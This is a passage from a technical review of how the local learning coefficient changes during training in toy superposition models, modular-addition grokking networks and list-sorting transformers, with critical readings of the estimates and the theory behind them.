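The model's 18 parameters are the 12 entries in $W$ and 6 biases. Rotating all the arrows together preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so the output doesn't change, which gives one free direction. At the 6-gon, Chen and colleagues checked that the loss rises quadratically in every other direction. Each of these 17 directions contributes $1/2$, so $\lambda = 8.5$.

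The 5-gon has the same free rotation and three more free directions: the two coordinates of the unused arrow and its bias. If the bias is negative and the arrow is short, the sixth output never turns on, and the arrow is too short to overcome the negative bias of any other output. Small changes to these three parameters therefore have no effect. Subtracting all four free directions leaves 14 constrained directions, so $\lambda = 7$.

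A new feature fixes three parameters that were free before, and the LLC rises by 1.5, which is the behaviour that advocates of the LLC hope for.

A third solution, the 5⁺-gon, has the same pentagon as the 5-gon, but its sixth output is always $1/12$ instead of 0. A small constant is a slightly better guess than zero, so the loss falls from 0.0687 to 0.0618. Because the sixth output is now active, any change to its bias or its arrow affects the reconstruction. The three free directions therefore disappear, and $\lambda$ rises to 8.5, the same as for the hexagon.

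| Solution | Features represented | Loss | LLC | Estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 5 | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| 5⁺-gon | 5 | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| 6-gon | 6 | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

The exact LLC rises by 1.5 both when the network learns to copy a sixth feature and when it only learns a better constant to output in that feature's place. Even the exact LLC alone therefore cannot distinguish these two changes, so it does not measure the number of circuits.

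The estimates in the last column come from SGLD. Chen and colleagues ran ten chains of 10,000 steps from each solution, and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the solution. The estimates are 6 to 17% too high. The estimate is also higher for the 5⁺-gon than for the 6-gon, although the true values are equal. The spread between chains is large enough to explain this difference.

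Exact learning coefficients are harder to get for the 4-gons. The curvature of the loss at a 4-gon depends on the direction of approach, so the usual counting gives several answers. In a model with four features, Chen and colleagues get 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5. They have only estimates for the 4-gons of the six-feature model, which is unfortunate because SGD spends much of its time there.

### When the posterior should switch

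The free-energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner with little data will prefer the 5-gon, and that one with more data will prefer the 6-gon. The 6-gon's loss is lower by 0.02055 and its LLC is higher by 1.5. If only these two terms matter, the two solutions are level when

$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n$$

which gives about 445 samples.

However, the losses in the table are average squared errors, while Chen and colleagues' probability model multiplies the squared error by one half. Including that factor reduces the 6-gon's advantage to 0.01028 per sample and moves the switch to about 1,010 samples.

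Chen and colleagues also include a constant term. Their prior is a standard normal distribution, which penalises large weights, so the hexagon's larger weights add 2.75 to its free energy. Using the tabulated losses, they predict a switch at 601 samples. The same calculation gives about 1,317 with the half included.

To find where the switch actually happens, they sampled the posterior with a standard Markov chain method. For each sample size, they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each. They classified every sampled network by the number of corners its arrows formed and the number of its positive biases. The most common solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at a sample size between 600 and 700.

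The paper presents this as agreement with the predicted 601. But its appendix describes the sampler as using the probability model that includes the half, and for that model the paper's method predicts 1,317, about twice the observed value. The agreement is genuine if the code left the half out; otherwise, two errors happened to cancel.

The constant term is too rough for a close match to mean much either way. Chen and colleagues evaluate the prior at a single point, but the 5-gon's three spare parameters can lie anywhere in a region. A rough calculation that treats this region as having sharp edges gives it only 1 to 2% of the prior probability for those parameters. That counts against the 5-gon by about 4, which is more than the whole constant they included. Correcting for this would lower the predictions from 1,317 to about 840 and from 601 to about 360. The constant also omits how steeply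 the loss rises around each polygon.

The sampling does support a complexity penalty of about the right size. If the two LLCs were equal, the constant of 2.75 alone would put the switch at 134 samples, or 268 with the factor of one half. In the experiment, the 5-gon was still favored at 500 samples, even though its loss is over 40% higher.

For the five-feature version, the theory makes the less obvious prediction that the 4⁺-gon will never dominate the posterior, even though it has a lower loss than the 4-gon (0.0567 against 0.0667). The 5-gon should overtake both before the 4⁺-gon can overtake the 4-gon. The sampled posterior matched this prediction, going straight from the 4-gon to the 5-gon.

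These comparisons hold only for a limited range of sample sizes. Below about 400 samples, many sampled networks do not resemble any known solution. At 4,000 samples, the sampling chains get stuck near their starting points.

### What happens during training

Chen and colleagues looked separately at whether SGD visits the same polygons. They trained on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes through the data, estimating the LLC every 30 passes. They started each run at a 4-gon with a little noise added because this made transitions easier to see.

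In the runs that changed at all, the loss stayed on a plateau, dropped suddenly, and settled on another. Each plateau matched a known solution, and each drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC. Chen and colleagues describe the two curves as opposing staircases. Their main example passes through two kinds of 4-gon and ends at a 5-gon.

Only about a quarter of the 30 seeds produced a transition, and Chen and colleagues plot all of those that did. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from networks drawn from the posterior at 100 samples. The losses again clustered at the levels of the known solutions, and plateaus with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs.

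Some of the height of these staircases probably comes from the estimator. A network on a high-loss plateau has lower-loss solutions nearby, and Chen and colleagues saw SGLD chains drift into them, which made some of their estimates at the highest plateaus negative. When the network drops to a lower plateau, fewer such solutions remain, so the estimate would rise even if the LLC had not changed.

They tried to correct for this in a separate set of estimates by using smaller steps for the solutions with higher loss. But they kept the number of steps at 10,000, even though the steps for the most degenerate solutions were a hundredth of the size used for the 5-gon and 6-gon. Chains that cover less distance also tend to give lower estimates, so the correction is biased in the same direction.

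Counting free parameters gives better evidence that the rise in the LLC is real. Some 4-gons have one or more dead outputs, whose biases are so negative that they never turn on. The parameters of a dead output are partly free. In the four-feature model, the LLC is 0 when all four outputs are dead, between 3 and 4.5 when one is dead, and between 4 and 5.5 when none are. Reactivating a dead output therefore constrains parameters, as the estimates suggest. Both the loss and the LLC do change in steps here, although the step sizes in the estimated LLC are unreliable.

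Only one of the transitions Chen and colleagues list for SGD, from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, has an exact LLC at both ends. It is the transition in which the LLC rises without the network learning to represent anything new.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Because the same polygons appear in the posterior and in training, Chen and colleagues hypothesized that every jump in training has a corresponding jump in the posterior, which they call its Bayesian antecedent.

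A jump during training lowers the loss. If the constants in the free-energy formula are ignored, the posterior makes the same jump at some sample size only if the LLC rises. Otherwise the new solution has a lower loss and no higher an LLC, so the posterior prefers it at every sample size. Every observed jump came with a rise in the estimated LLC. When the constants were included, there was evidence of a matching posterior jump in all but two cases. In those two, the posterior jump would occur at such a small sample size that the formula may not apply.

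This supports the hypothesis less than it appears to, because the known solutions of this model with lower loss nearly always have a higher LLC, so almost any jump to a lower loss would satisfy the hypothesis. A sharper test needs a system in which the loss and the LLC can fall together. A model that groks may be one, since Cullen and colleagues describe the move to a generalising solution as a fall in the LLC.

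The hypothesis also applies in only one direction. The posterior jumps from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD do so, even though their training sets had 1,000 examples, a size at which most of the sampled posterior was already at the 6-gon. They suggest that the jump may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. So the free energy does not predict where a training run will end. Later work has tested whether it predicts how long a transition takes, using this model and modular addition.

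### Twenty seeds and a sparsity sweep

Chen and colleagues started from solutions they already understood and looked at the LLC when the network moved between them. Someone using the LLC as a detector has to do the reverse and infer from a change in the LLC whether a circuit has formed. An unreviewed 2026 blog post tests this inference in the same kind of model, again with two hidden dimensions.

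Its author looked for a jump in the effective rank of $W$, which measures how evenly the network uses its two dimensions and cannot exceed 2. In a clear example, the effective rank stays at about 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00. Only about 25% of 20 seeds, all with the same settings, showed this pattern. In those runs, the estimated LLC was consistently higher at the middle of the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

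That comparison would be more convincing if the random points had been matched for time. The jump happens late in training, so if the estimate drifted upwards throughout, it would be higher at any late point than at most random ones, with or without a jump. It would help to show that the estimate changes faster during the jump than just before and just after it.

Effective rank is also a poor marker for the transitions that Chen and colleagues studied. The arrows of any regular polygon use both dimensions equally, so the 4-gon, 5-gon and 6-gon all have an effective rank of exactly 2, and a network could add a fifth and a sixth feature without changing it. The jump from 1.81 might be the arrival of the fourth arrow, because one formula for effective rank, the participation ratio, gives 1.80 for a square with one corner missing. The post doesn't state which formula it uses, so this is only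 a guess. If it is right, the elevated LLC at clean jumps agrees with Chen and colleagues, who estimate that the LLC rises from about 3.0 to 5.3 when the square gains its missing corner.

The post's other timing result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the LLC is a general circuit detector. Features emerged around step 700, well before the jump in rank, and the measurable change in the LLC coincided with the jump. If the circuits are the copying circuits, most of them had already formed by the time the LLC changed.

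The low proportion of clean runs is less surprising. Chen and colleagues also saw transitions in only about a quarter of their seeds, though they started training differently and were looking for different events. An earlier article in the Transformer Circuits Thread on a version of this model reports sometimes training several seeds and keeping the one with the lowest loss, to avoid poor local minima. It also reports that this problem became much smaller with more than three hidden dimensions. A quarter may therefore be typical of toy models with two hidden dimensions but not of larger networks.

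The blog post relies most on a comparison between levels of sparsity, the probability that a feature is inactive. At a sparsity of 0.3, features are active so often that overlapping them would raise the loss too much, so the network keeps two features at right angles and ignores the others. No superposition forms and the rank does not jump, so the reading from a detector of circuit formation should change relatively little. But the estimated LLC drifted about three times as much over training as it did at a sparsity of 0.7, the standard setting in these experiments. The post concludes that the drift mostly reflects changes unrelated to circuits.

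The result rules out using total drift as a detector, but the runs at 0.3 are not a clean control. In those runs the network still learns to copy two features, so two circuits form without superposition. It also has to learn a constant to output for each feature it ignores. When features are often active, the best constant is well above zero, so those outputs are switched on and the data constrain their parameters. The same thing happened with the 5⁺-gon, where learning a constant raised the exact LLC by as much as learning a feature. The counting argument therefore implies that the LLC should rise substantially even without superposition.

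The sampler may also exaggerate the difference. At a sparsity of 0.3, the average input has 2.3 times as many active features as at 0.7. This probably makes the loss steeper in many directions, which would raise the estimate at a fixed temperature even if the LLC were the same. Repeating the measurement at several temperatures would show how much of the threefold difference comes from this effect.

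Chen and colleagues claim that the LLC estimate steps up when training moves between two plateaus, not that the LLC changes only when circuits form. Drift is the wrong statistic for testing this claim. A suitable test would measure the step at each transition and compare it with ordinary changes over equally long periods without a transition, and ideally with a predicted size such as 1.5. The post's threefold figure cannot replace that comparison, because the post gives no formula for drift and no spread across seeds.

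The blog post therefore narrows the result of Chen and colleagues without contradicting it. In this model, the LLC usually rises during a transition between known solutions, but a rise is poor evidence that a circuit has formed. The exact values for the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon already imply the second point, without any sampling or training.

### More features than a polygon can hold

All of these results depend on having a handful of features in two dimensions, where the solutions are few and far apart. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of model with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow networks, the features split into one group whose arrows had similar lengths and another whose arrows had almost no length. As the networks got wider, the first group grew continuously until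 it included every feature.

Guo and colleagues compared trained networks of different widths and did not measure the LLC, so their results do not show how a single network or its LLC changes during training. But their model has no small set of polygons to move between. With $m$ hidden dimensions, each feature has $m+1$ parameters of its own, so by the same counting each new feature could add up to $(m+1)/2$ to the LLC. If such a network also learns its features gradually, the LLC curve might still rise smoothly, with no step when the network learns a particular feature.

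## Modular addition and grokking

In the toy model of superposition, the LLC usually rises when the network learns something. In modular addition, researchers expect the LLC to fall when the network groks, because the general method it finds should leave more parameters free than memorising the answers did. Researchers have reverse-engineered this method in unusual detail, so they can check what a change in the LLC corresponds to.

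### The Fourier circuit

Addition modulo $p$ works like addition on a clock with $p$ hours. The network receives two integers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. There are only $p^2$ possible pairs, so researchers train the network on some of them and use the rest to test whether it has learned the rule.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with $p=113$ on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in this experiment was also a single training step.)

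The trained network adds by rotating. It uses a handful of frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, and for each one the computation has three steps:

1. The input weights convert $a$ into $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, the coordinates of a point that has moved around a circle by the angle $w_ka$. They do the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using identities such as $\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$.
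3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. Sums larger than $p$ need no special treatment, because an extra $p$ only adds whole turns of the circle.

The network then adds the scores from all its frequencies. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With $k=14$, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because $14\times8=112$ is one short of 113. Nanda and colleagues' network used $k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one off by 8 scores 1.4.

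Ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten corresponding directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

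Researchers later called this algorithm the clock, and found a variant they called the pizza. A pizza network adds the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The sum lies on a line halfway between the two angles, which is enough to identify the answer, but the sum is very short when the two points are nearly opposite each other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that one abstract algorithm underlies networks that look different. Most of the LLC measurements come from small networks without attention. If the claim is right, these networks probably learn some form of the same circuit as the transformer, but their weights need not match the transformer's in detail.

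### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

To find out when the circuit forms, Nanda and colleagues used their ablations to define two measures computed throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the outputs. It can fall while memorised answers still hide the circuit's contribution. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting those frequencies. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for pairs it had memorised.

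| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit therefore forms over about 8,000 epochs while the training and test losses barely move. The test loss drops only during cleanup, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes what is left of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok.

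Two papers from 2026 describe a similar order of events in other architectures. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* finds that weight decay prunes unneeded frequencies in two-layer networks, turning a perturbed Fourier representation into a clean one. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* extracts the phases of the waves in the weights of ReLU MLPs and uses them to build idealised networks. Heavy label noise had kept some networks at 0.40% accuracy, but their idealised versions reached 95.8%. The method also recovered substantial accuracy from checkpoints that had fitted the training data but not yet generalised.

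The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present. However, the idealised networks have clean waves that the original networks lack, so their accuracy shows only that the weights contain the right phases. Showing that the original network already uses those phases would require an intervention on that network.

Restricted and excluded loss are good measures to compare the LLC against, but computing them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say that larger models will need measures that do not depend on the task. The LLC is a candidate if it responds to the circuit.

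### Estimates for fully trained networks

A hackathon project in October 2023 produced the first LLC estimates for modular addition. In networks that had generalised, the estimate grew almost exactly in proportion to $p$, at about $8p$. This is twice the rate the team calculated for a single circuit, and they suggested that the solutions might contain at least two circuits.

For comparison, they trained the same architecture on a random operation, which has no rule to learn and which the network can only memorise. The estimate then grew roughly with $p^2$. Up to $p=25$, it matched the number of memorised pairs, $0.8p^2$, apart from a constant offset. (The networks trained on 80% of the pairs.)

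If we ignore the offset, these trends give an LLC of 200 for the rule and 500 for memorisation at $p=25$, and 424 and 2,247 at $p=53$. They suggest that the LLC should fall when a network replaces memorised answers with the rule. But the figure of 2,247 is an extrapolation. The memorising networks became hard to train as $p$ grew, and the authors trusted both sets of estimates only for $p$ between about 23 and 25.

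The comparison also requires keeping the architecture fixed. Lakkapragada mentions an unpublished test in which a wide ReLU network memorised a sine wave and a linear model in the Fourier basis learned it properly. The memorising network had the lower LLC because it was much more degenerate.

The project's most relevant result for circuit detection is that LLC estimates varied little across networks with different numbers of circuits. At $p=53$, different training runs learned between four and seven circles, each at its own frequency, but the estimates were all within about 10% of each other. If each circle constrained its own share of the parameters, a network with seven would have an LLC 75% higher than one with four.

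The paper suggests that a low loss needs only some of the circles, so the set of near-optimal parameters consists of several crossing pieces. The loss $u^2v^2$ behaves this way and has the same LLC, $1/2$, as $u^2$ alone. The paper acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete, because networks with several circles have a lower loss than it implies. Nanda and colleagues' ablations raise the same difficulty, since each of their five frequencies contributed to the low final loss. But that loss was only about $2.4\times10^{-7}$, and changes from so low a level would hardly affect a sampler at a practical temperature. The estimate may therefore count the parameters needed for a fairly good solution, which does not need all the frequencies.

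### Estimates during training

The hackathon project also estimated the LLC at checkpoints during training. It restricted the sampler to moves at right angles to the gradient, to keep it from drifting toward lower loss. The project reported that the estimate correlated closely with the loss on unseen pairs, even though the sampler used only training data.

One reader could not find the start of generalisation in the LLC curve, although the test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply. The estimate did begin to rise more steeply, but the falling training loss could also explain that. The objection is reasonable, because an estimate at a checkpoint still on a slope of the training loss tends to be too low and then to rise as that loss falls. Restricting the sampler's movement should reduce this error but may not remove it. These networks also generalised early, so their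 training and test losses were changing at nearly the same time.

A later forum post plots the LLC of a simple grokking network over training, as estimated with the *DevInterp* library. The curve closely follows the test loss, and the match is much easier to see here, although the estimate again comes only from the training data. According to the post, this is unsurprising in one way, because in Watanabe's theory a Bayesian learner with $n$ samples has an expected excess test error of about $\lambda/n$, so a lower LLC should mean better generalisation. It is also surprising, because SGD is not a Bayesian learner and taking more training steps is not the same as seeing more samples.

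Cullen and colleagues repeated the measurement with 100 seeds. Their network has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their inputs, and it learns addition modulo 53 from 40% of the pairs. On average over the seeds, the training loss drops sharply almost at once. The estimated LLC then rises to a peak and falls, while accuracy on the training pairs hardly changes and accuracy on the unseen pairs rises sharply. The estimate keeps falling after both accuracies have levelled off, then plateaus.

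With 100 seeds, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence in one run. But averaging can obscure differences in timing, because seeds that grok early and seeds that grok late contribute to the same smooth curve. Aligning the runs by when each one grokked would help show whether the LLC still falls at the same point relative to grokking.

Cullen and colleagues also vary the network width, the learning rate, the weight decay and $p$, and find a similar relationship each time. They measure the severity of grokking by the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run, counting only runs that end with at least 95% validation accuracy. Higher learning rates make grokking less severe and lower the peak in the LLC estimate. This is better evidence than repeated seeds alone, because the LLC curve changes along with grokking. But the learning rate affects many things at once, so this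 result does not show that one causes the other.

### Does the LLC follow formation or cleanup?

All these studies compare the LLC with the test loss. To test the LLC as a circuit detector, it is more important to compare it with the Fourier circuit itself. In Nanda and colleagues' network, that circuit forms thousands of epochs before the test loss falls. If the LLC follows the test loss, it detects the removal of the memorised solution rather than the formation of the circuit.

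Cullen and colleagues' learning-coefficient curve fits the cleanup phase better than the circuit-formation phase. The estimate falls as accuracy on unseen pairs rises, and it keeps falling after accuracy levels off, when there may still be redundant weights to remove.

But the rise before the peak could have more than one cause. While the memorised solution is still in place, the growing circuit may constrain parameters that had been free, so that the LLC peaks when the network has both. The LLC would then rise as the circuit forms and fall during cleanup. Formation could instead lower the LLC. Once the circuit fits the training pairs, some of the weights that memorised them no longer matter, and they become free before weight decay removes them. Cullen and colleagues do not plot a Fourier measure, so their curves don't show which possibility is right.

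No published study appears to plot an LLC estimate alongside restricted or excluded loss. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) comes fairly close. It estimates the LLC at 100 checkpoints of a network learning addition modulo 53, as part of a study that measures features with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into a larger number of components. However, counting these components does not show whether the network uses the key frequencies. The experiment also has only one seed and a very low inverse temperature, $n\beta=2$. With its localisation strength of 5, a direction gets half its full weight in the quadratic formula only when its curvature reaches 2.5. Cullen and colleagues use $n\beta=30$ with the same localisation strength, which lowers that threshold to about 0.17 if the chains run long enough.

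In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and find that the weights that encode the input numbers concentrate on a few frequencies between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The weights also become simpler over the same period, as measured by an estimate of how compressible they are. But the researchers calculate the learning coefficient in a separate, simpler model, not in the transformer.

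The missing experiment looks quite easy. Nanda and colleagues released their code and checkpoints, so researchers could estimate the LLC on the same network, where they already know when the circuit formed. Grokking also suits the estimator. After memorisation the training loss is close to zero, so the sampler can reduce it only slightly, and the error from estimating at a checkpoint where the loss still slopes downward should be small throughout circuit formation and cleanup.

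*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports that networks trained with heavy label noise develop much of the Fourier structure but never generalise. These networks would provide another test. The LLC should change in them if it responds to the Fourier structure, but it should not show its usual fall if it responds only to cleanup.

Even if the estimate fell at exactly the right time, the LLC itself might not have fallen. Weight decay also shrinks the weights during grokking, which can make the loss less steep and so lower an estimate at a fixed temperature without changing the exponent. This does not easily explain the whole curve, because late in Cullen and colleagues' runs the estimate keeps falling while the Hessian trace rises.

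### Checking the theory with numbers

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the LLC before and after grokking. The formulas are meant to explain why the LLC falls, but taken literally they predict that it rises.

Each neuron in their network has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights. Doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the network's function unchanged, because the neuron squares its input. Each neuron therefore has $3p-1$ directions that can affect the function. If $K$ neurons all do different things, counting $1/2$ for each direction gives an LLC after grokking of

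$$\lambda_{\text{late}} = \tfrac12 K(3p-1)$$

For the memorising solution, they assume that the first layer stays frozen at its random starting values and that only the $pK$ output weights adapt. This gives

$$\tfrac12 p(2p-1) \le \lambda_{\text{memorising}} \le \tfrac12 pK$$

With $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$, the memorising solution has an LLC between about 2,783 and 27,136. The upper end is relevant here, because 1,024 random neurons almost surely respond to the 2,809 possible inputs in independent ways. The generalising solution has an LLC of 80,896, about three times that upper end, although it should be lower according to the theory. The LLC would still be too high at other sizes, because the ratio of $\lambda_{\text{late}}$ to the upper bound is $3-1/p$ at every width.

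The problem arises partly because the two formulas count different parameters. The memorising formula leaves out the first layer, but the estimator varies all the weights at every checkpoint. Including the first layer can only add constrained directions to the memorising solution, so the comparison underestimates that solution's LLC.

The formula for the generalising solution also gives too high a value for this task. It counts every change to the network's quadratic function, including changes that don't affect the output on any modular-addition input. Across all 2,809 inputs, the network outputs $2{,}809\times53=148{,}877$ numbers, so the data can't constrain more than 148,877 directions. At a solution without unusual singularities, the LLC is half the number of constrained directions, so it can't exceed about 74,438.

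The limit is much lower for the loss that the estimator uses, which covers only about 1,124 training pairs. These pairs constrain at most 59,572 directions, so the LLC can be at most about 29,786. A memorising solution with both layers free and a generalising solution whose neurons all differ could both be close to this limit. The corrected comparison therefore predicts neither a rise nor a fall.

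Cullen and colleagues answer that the generalising solution may use fewer distinct neurons, in which case $K_{\text{eff}}$, the number that are distinct and active, replaces $K$ in the formula. They call $\lambda_{\text{late}}$ a generic reference value and acknowledge that trained networks may have a lower LLC. The formula gives a value below 27,136 only if at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons remain distinct and active.

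This is plausible, because a Fourier solution is highly structured and weight decay removes redundant weights. But in Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the final LLC estimate grows in proportion to network width, even though networks of every width generalise. They infer that a wider network is not just a small solution with redundant neurons added. Both claims can be true only if the number of distinct neurons grows with width but stays below about a third of the total. One could check this by counting the distinct neurons in the trained networks.

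The experiments on size provide only weak support for the formula. The final estimate grows linearly with both $p$ and $K$, as the formula predicts, but the network has $3pK$ parameters, so any quantity proportional to the number of parameters would too. The hackathon project also found linear growth with $p$, but its estimates grew more slowly than the width of the network.

Comparing the size of the estimates with the formulas cannot settle the matter. When Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's step size and localisation strength, the estimate for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude. They therefore fixed the settings and interpreted only relative changes. The same caution applies to the factor-of-two difference between the hackathon estimates and the theory for a single circuit.

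These figures also weaken the Bayesian explanation for why the LLC follows the test loss. The formula $\lambda/n$ is an approximation for large $n$, but here $n$ is about 1,124, which is below even the lower bound of 2,783 for the memorising solution. The match needs another explanation, such as weight decay lowering both quantities as it removes the memorised solution.

### Can free energy predict how long grokking takes?

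Lakkapragada tested whether singular learning theory can predict how long a transition takes. He adapted the Arrhenius law from chemistry. Under that law, the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the energy barrier the molecules must cross. In his version, the number of training steps between memorisation and grokking depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two states.

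He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs, and estimated the LLC before and after grokking. Only 168 of them grokked. For these runs, he plotted the logarithm of the transition time against the free-energy difference. The fitted line sloped downwards but explained little of the variation.

Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with his hypothesis, but it is unclear which slope the hypothesis predicts. He defines the difference as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after it, which is positive when the free energy falls, but he also states that it is negative. In his formula, the time increases with this difference if the inverse temperature is positive, so the line should slope upwards. The downward slope supports the hypothesis only if he plotted the free energy after grokking minus the free energy before it.

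Excluding the 332 networks that did not grok could also distort the slope. Some of them might have grokked with more training, and they would have been the slowest to do so. Leaving them out narrows the range of grokking times and may hide or exaggerate a relationship.

The comparison to chemistry has a more basic problem. The Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, while Lakkapragada measures the difference in free energy between them. A network could have a much lower free energy after grokking and still take a long time to grok because the barrier is high. Lakkapragada proposes estimating the barrier in future work.

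He repeated the test on 60 toy models of superposition, which can go through several transitions in one run. He counted a transition wherever the smoothed training loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease over the run. This time the line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards when he used a simpler detection method without smoothing. The transition times also fell into three clusters, which he thinks may come partly from the detection method. He calls the result inconclusive.

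## Sorting lists and in-context linear regression

In modular addition, a fall in the LLC may reflect the removal of memorised answers rather than the formation of a circuit. Sorting avoids this ambiguity. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) reports no difference between training and validation loss, so the networks had no memorised solution to remove. The estimated LLC still fell, long after the networks had learned to sort.

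### How one layer of attention sorts a list

The network receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50 in random order, then a separator, then the same numbers in increasing order. From the separator onwards, it must predict each next number. It is a transformer with one layer of attention and no MLP, so all the information it gets about the list must pass through its attention heads.

Callum McDougall reverse-engineered the two-head version in 2023 by decomposing its weights, without using the LLC. Two matrices describe each head, both with a row and a column for each of the 52 tokens. The attention matrix (the QK circuit) shows how strongly the current number attends to every other number. The copying matrix (the OV circuit) shows how much attending to one number raises the score of each possible prediction.

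In the trained network, the head attends most from each number to the numbers just above it in value. The copying matrix has large positive values on its diagonal, so attending to a number raises that number's score. If the current number is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15, the head attends more to 12 than to 15 and copies 12. Repeating this step produces the sorted list.

The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from reading the weights, which is more convincing in a one-layer network than in a deep one because no later layer can transform the heads' output. But Urdshals and Urdshals call their interpretation approximate, and they did not alter the attention matrix to check whether sorting changes as expected.

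### The LLC falls after accuracy reaches 100%

In an August 2024 forum post, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, Micurie and Urdshals estimated the LLC throughout training. Their one-head network reached 100% accuracy at about step 100. Around step 1,000, the estimated LLC began to fall while accuracy stayed the same. At about this time, regular stripes replaced a noisier pattern in the copying matrix.

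In the two-head network, the LLC also began to fall around step 1,000. When the LLC peaked, both heads copied much of the same vocabulary. As it fell, they divided the vocabulary, with each head copying the numbers in its own ranges. Urdshals and Nasufi (2024), in *Structure Development in List Sorting Transformers*, call this vocabulary-splitting.

The network's behaviour can change while its accuracy stays constant, because accuracy depends only on the top prediction. Urdshals and Urdshals found that during vocabulary-splitting, the loss fell further on ordinary lists but not on lists of closely spaced numbers.

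Micurie and Urdshals find it intuitive that the division of the vocabulary between heads causes the LLC to fall, but say they lack conclusive evidence. It can't be the only cause, because the LLC also falls, though only slightly, in the one-head network, which has no second head to share the vocabulary with.

It is also unclear why dividing the vocabulary should lower the LLC. Suppose both heads attend to the number 30 but only the first copies it. The second head's copying weight for 30 must stay at zero, because any other value would change the prediction. That weight can vary freely only if the head also stops attending to 30. Urdshals and Urdshals report that the attention matrices also divide into regions, which may free some of these weights, but they do not calculate how far the LLC should fall.

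The estimate could also fall as the network grows more confident. Each sorted list has only one correct continuation, so the network can keep reducing its loss by making the right answer more probable. This flattens the loss. In a choice between two numbers, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. The curvature falls from 0.09 at $p=0.9$ to about 0.001 at $p=0.999$.

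For the two-head network, Urdshals and Urdshals used $n\beta\approx82$ and a localisation strength of 56. At these settings, the quadratic formula gives a direction half its full weight when its curvature is about 0.68. As the network becomes more confident, the curvature of some directions could fall below this value, which would lower the estimate without changing the LLC. Urdshals and Urdshals looked for settings where small adjustments barely changed the estimate, which makes such an error less likely but does not rule it out.

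### Changing the network and the data

Micurie and Urdshals repeated the measurement with different networks and data, and Urdshals and Urdshals later extended these experiments.

| Network | Estimated LLC | Change in the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads, standard training | Falls from about step 1,000 | Divide the vocabulary |
| Two heads, no layer normalisation | Peaks at step 27,000, then falls | Divide the vocabulary |
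| Two heads, no weight decay | Falls | Divide the vocabulary less cleanly |
| Two heads, neither | Peaks just before step 400, falls until step 10,000, then rises slightly | Divide the vocabulary, with noisier matrices |
| Two heads, noisy data | Does not fall | One head comes to oppose the other |
| Three heads | Falls, but does not register the third head's later change | Two divide the vocabulary; the third later opposes them |
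| Four heads | Falls sharply near step 5,000 | Two divide the vocabulary; a third comes to oppose the others near step 5,000 |
| Cumulative-sum task | Rises, then levels off | No later reorganisation |

The runs without layer normalisation (a step that rescales the network's internal vectors) give the best evidence on timing. Without it, the network learns so slowly that it sorts with only about 90% accuracy after 60,000 steps. The LLC peak moves from around step 1,000 to step 27,000, and the heads specialise as the LLC falls afterwards. A shared training schedule would not delay both the peak and the specialisation by so much. The LLC also falls without weight decay, so the fall does not require explicit pressure towards small weights.

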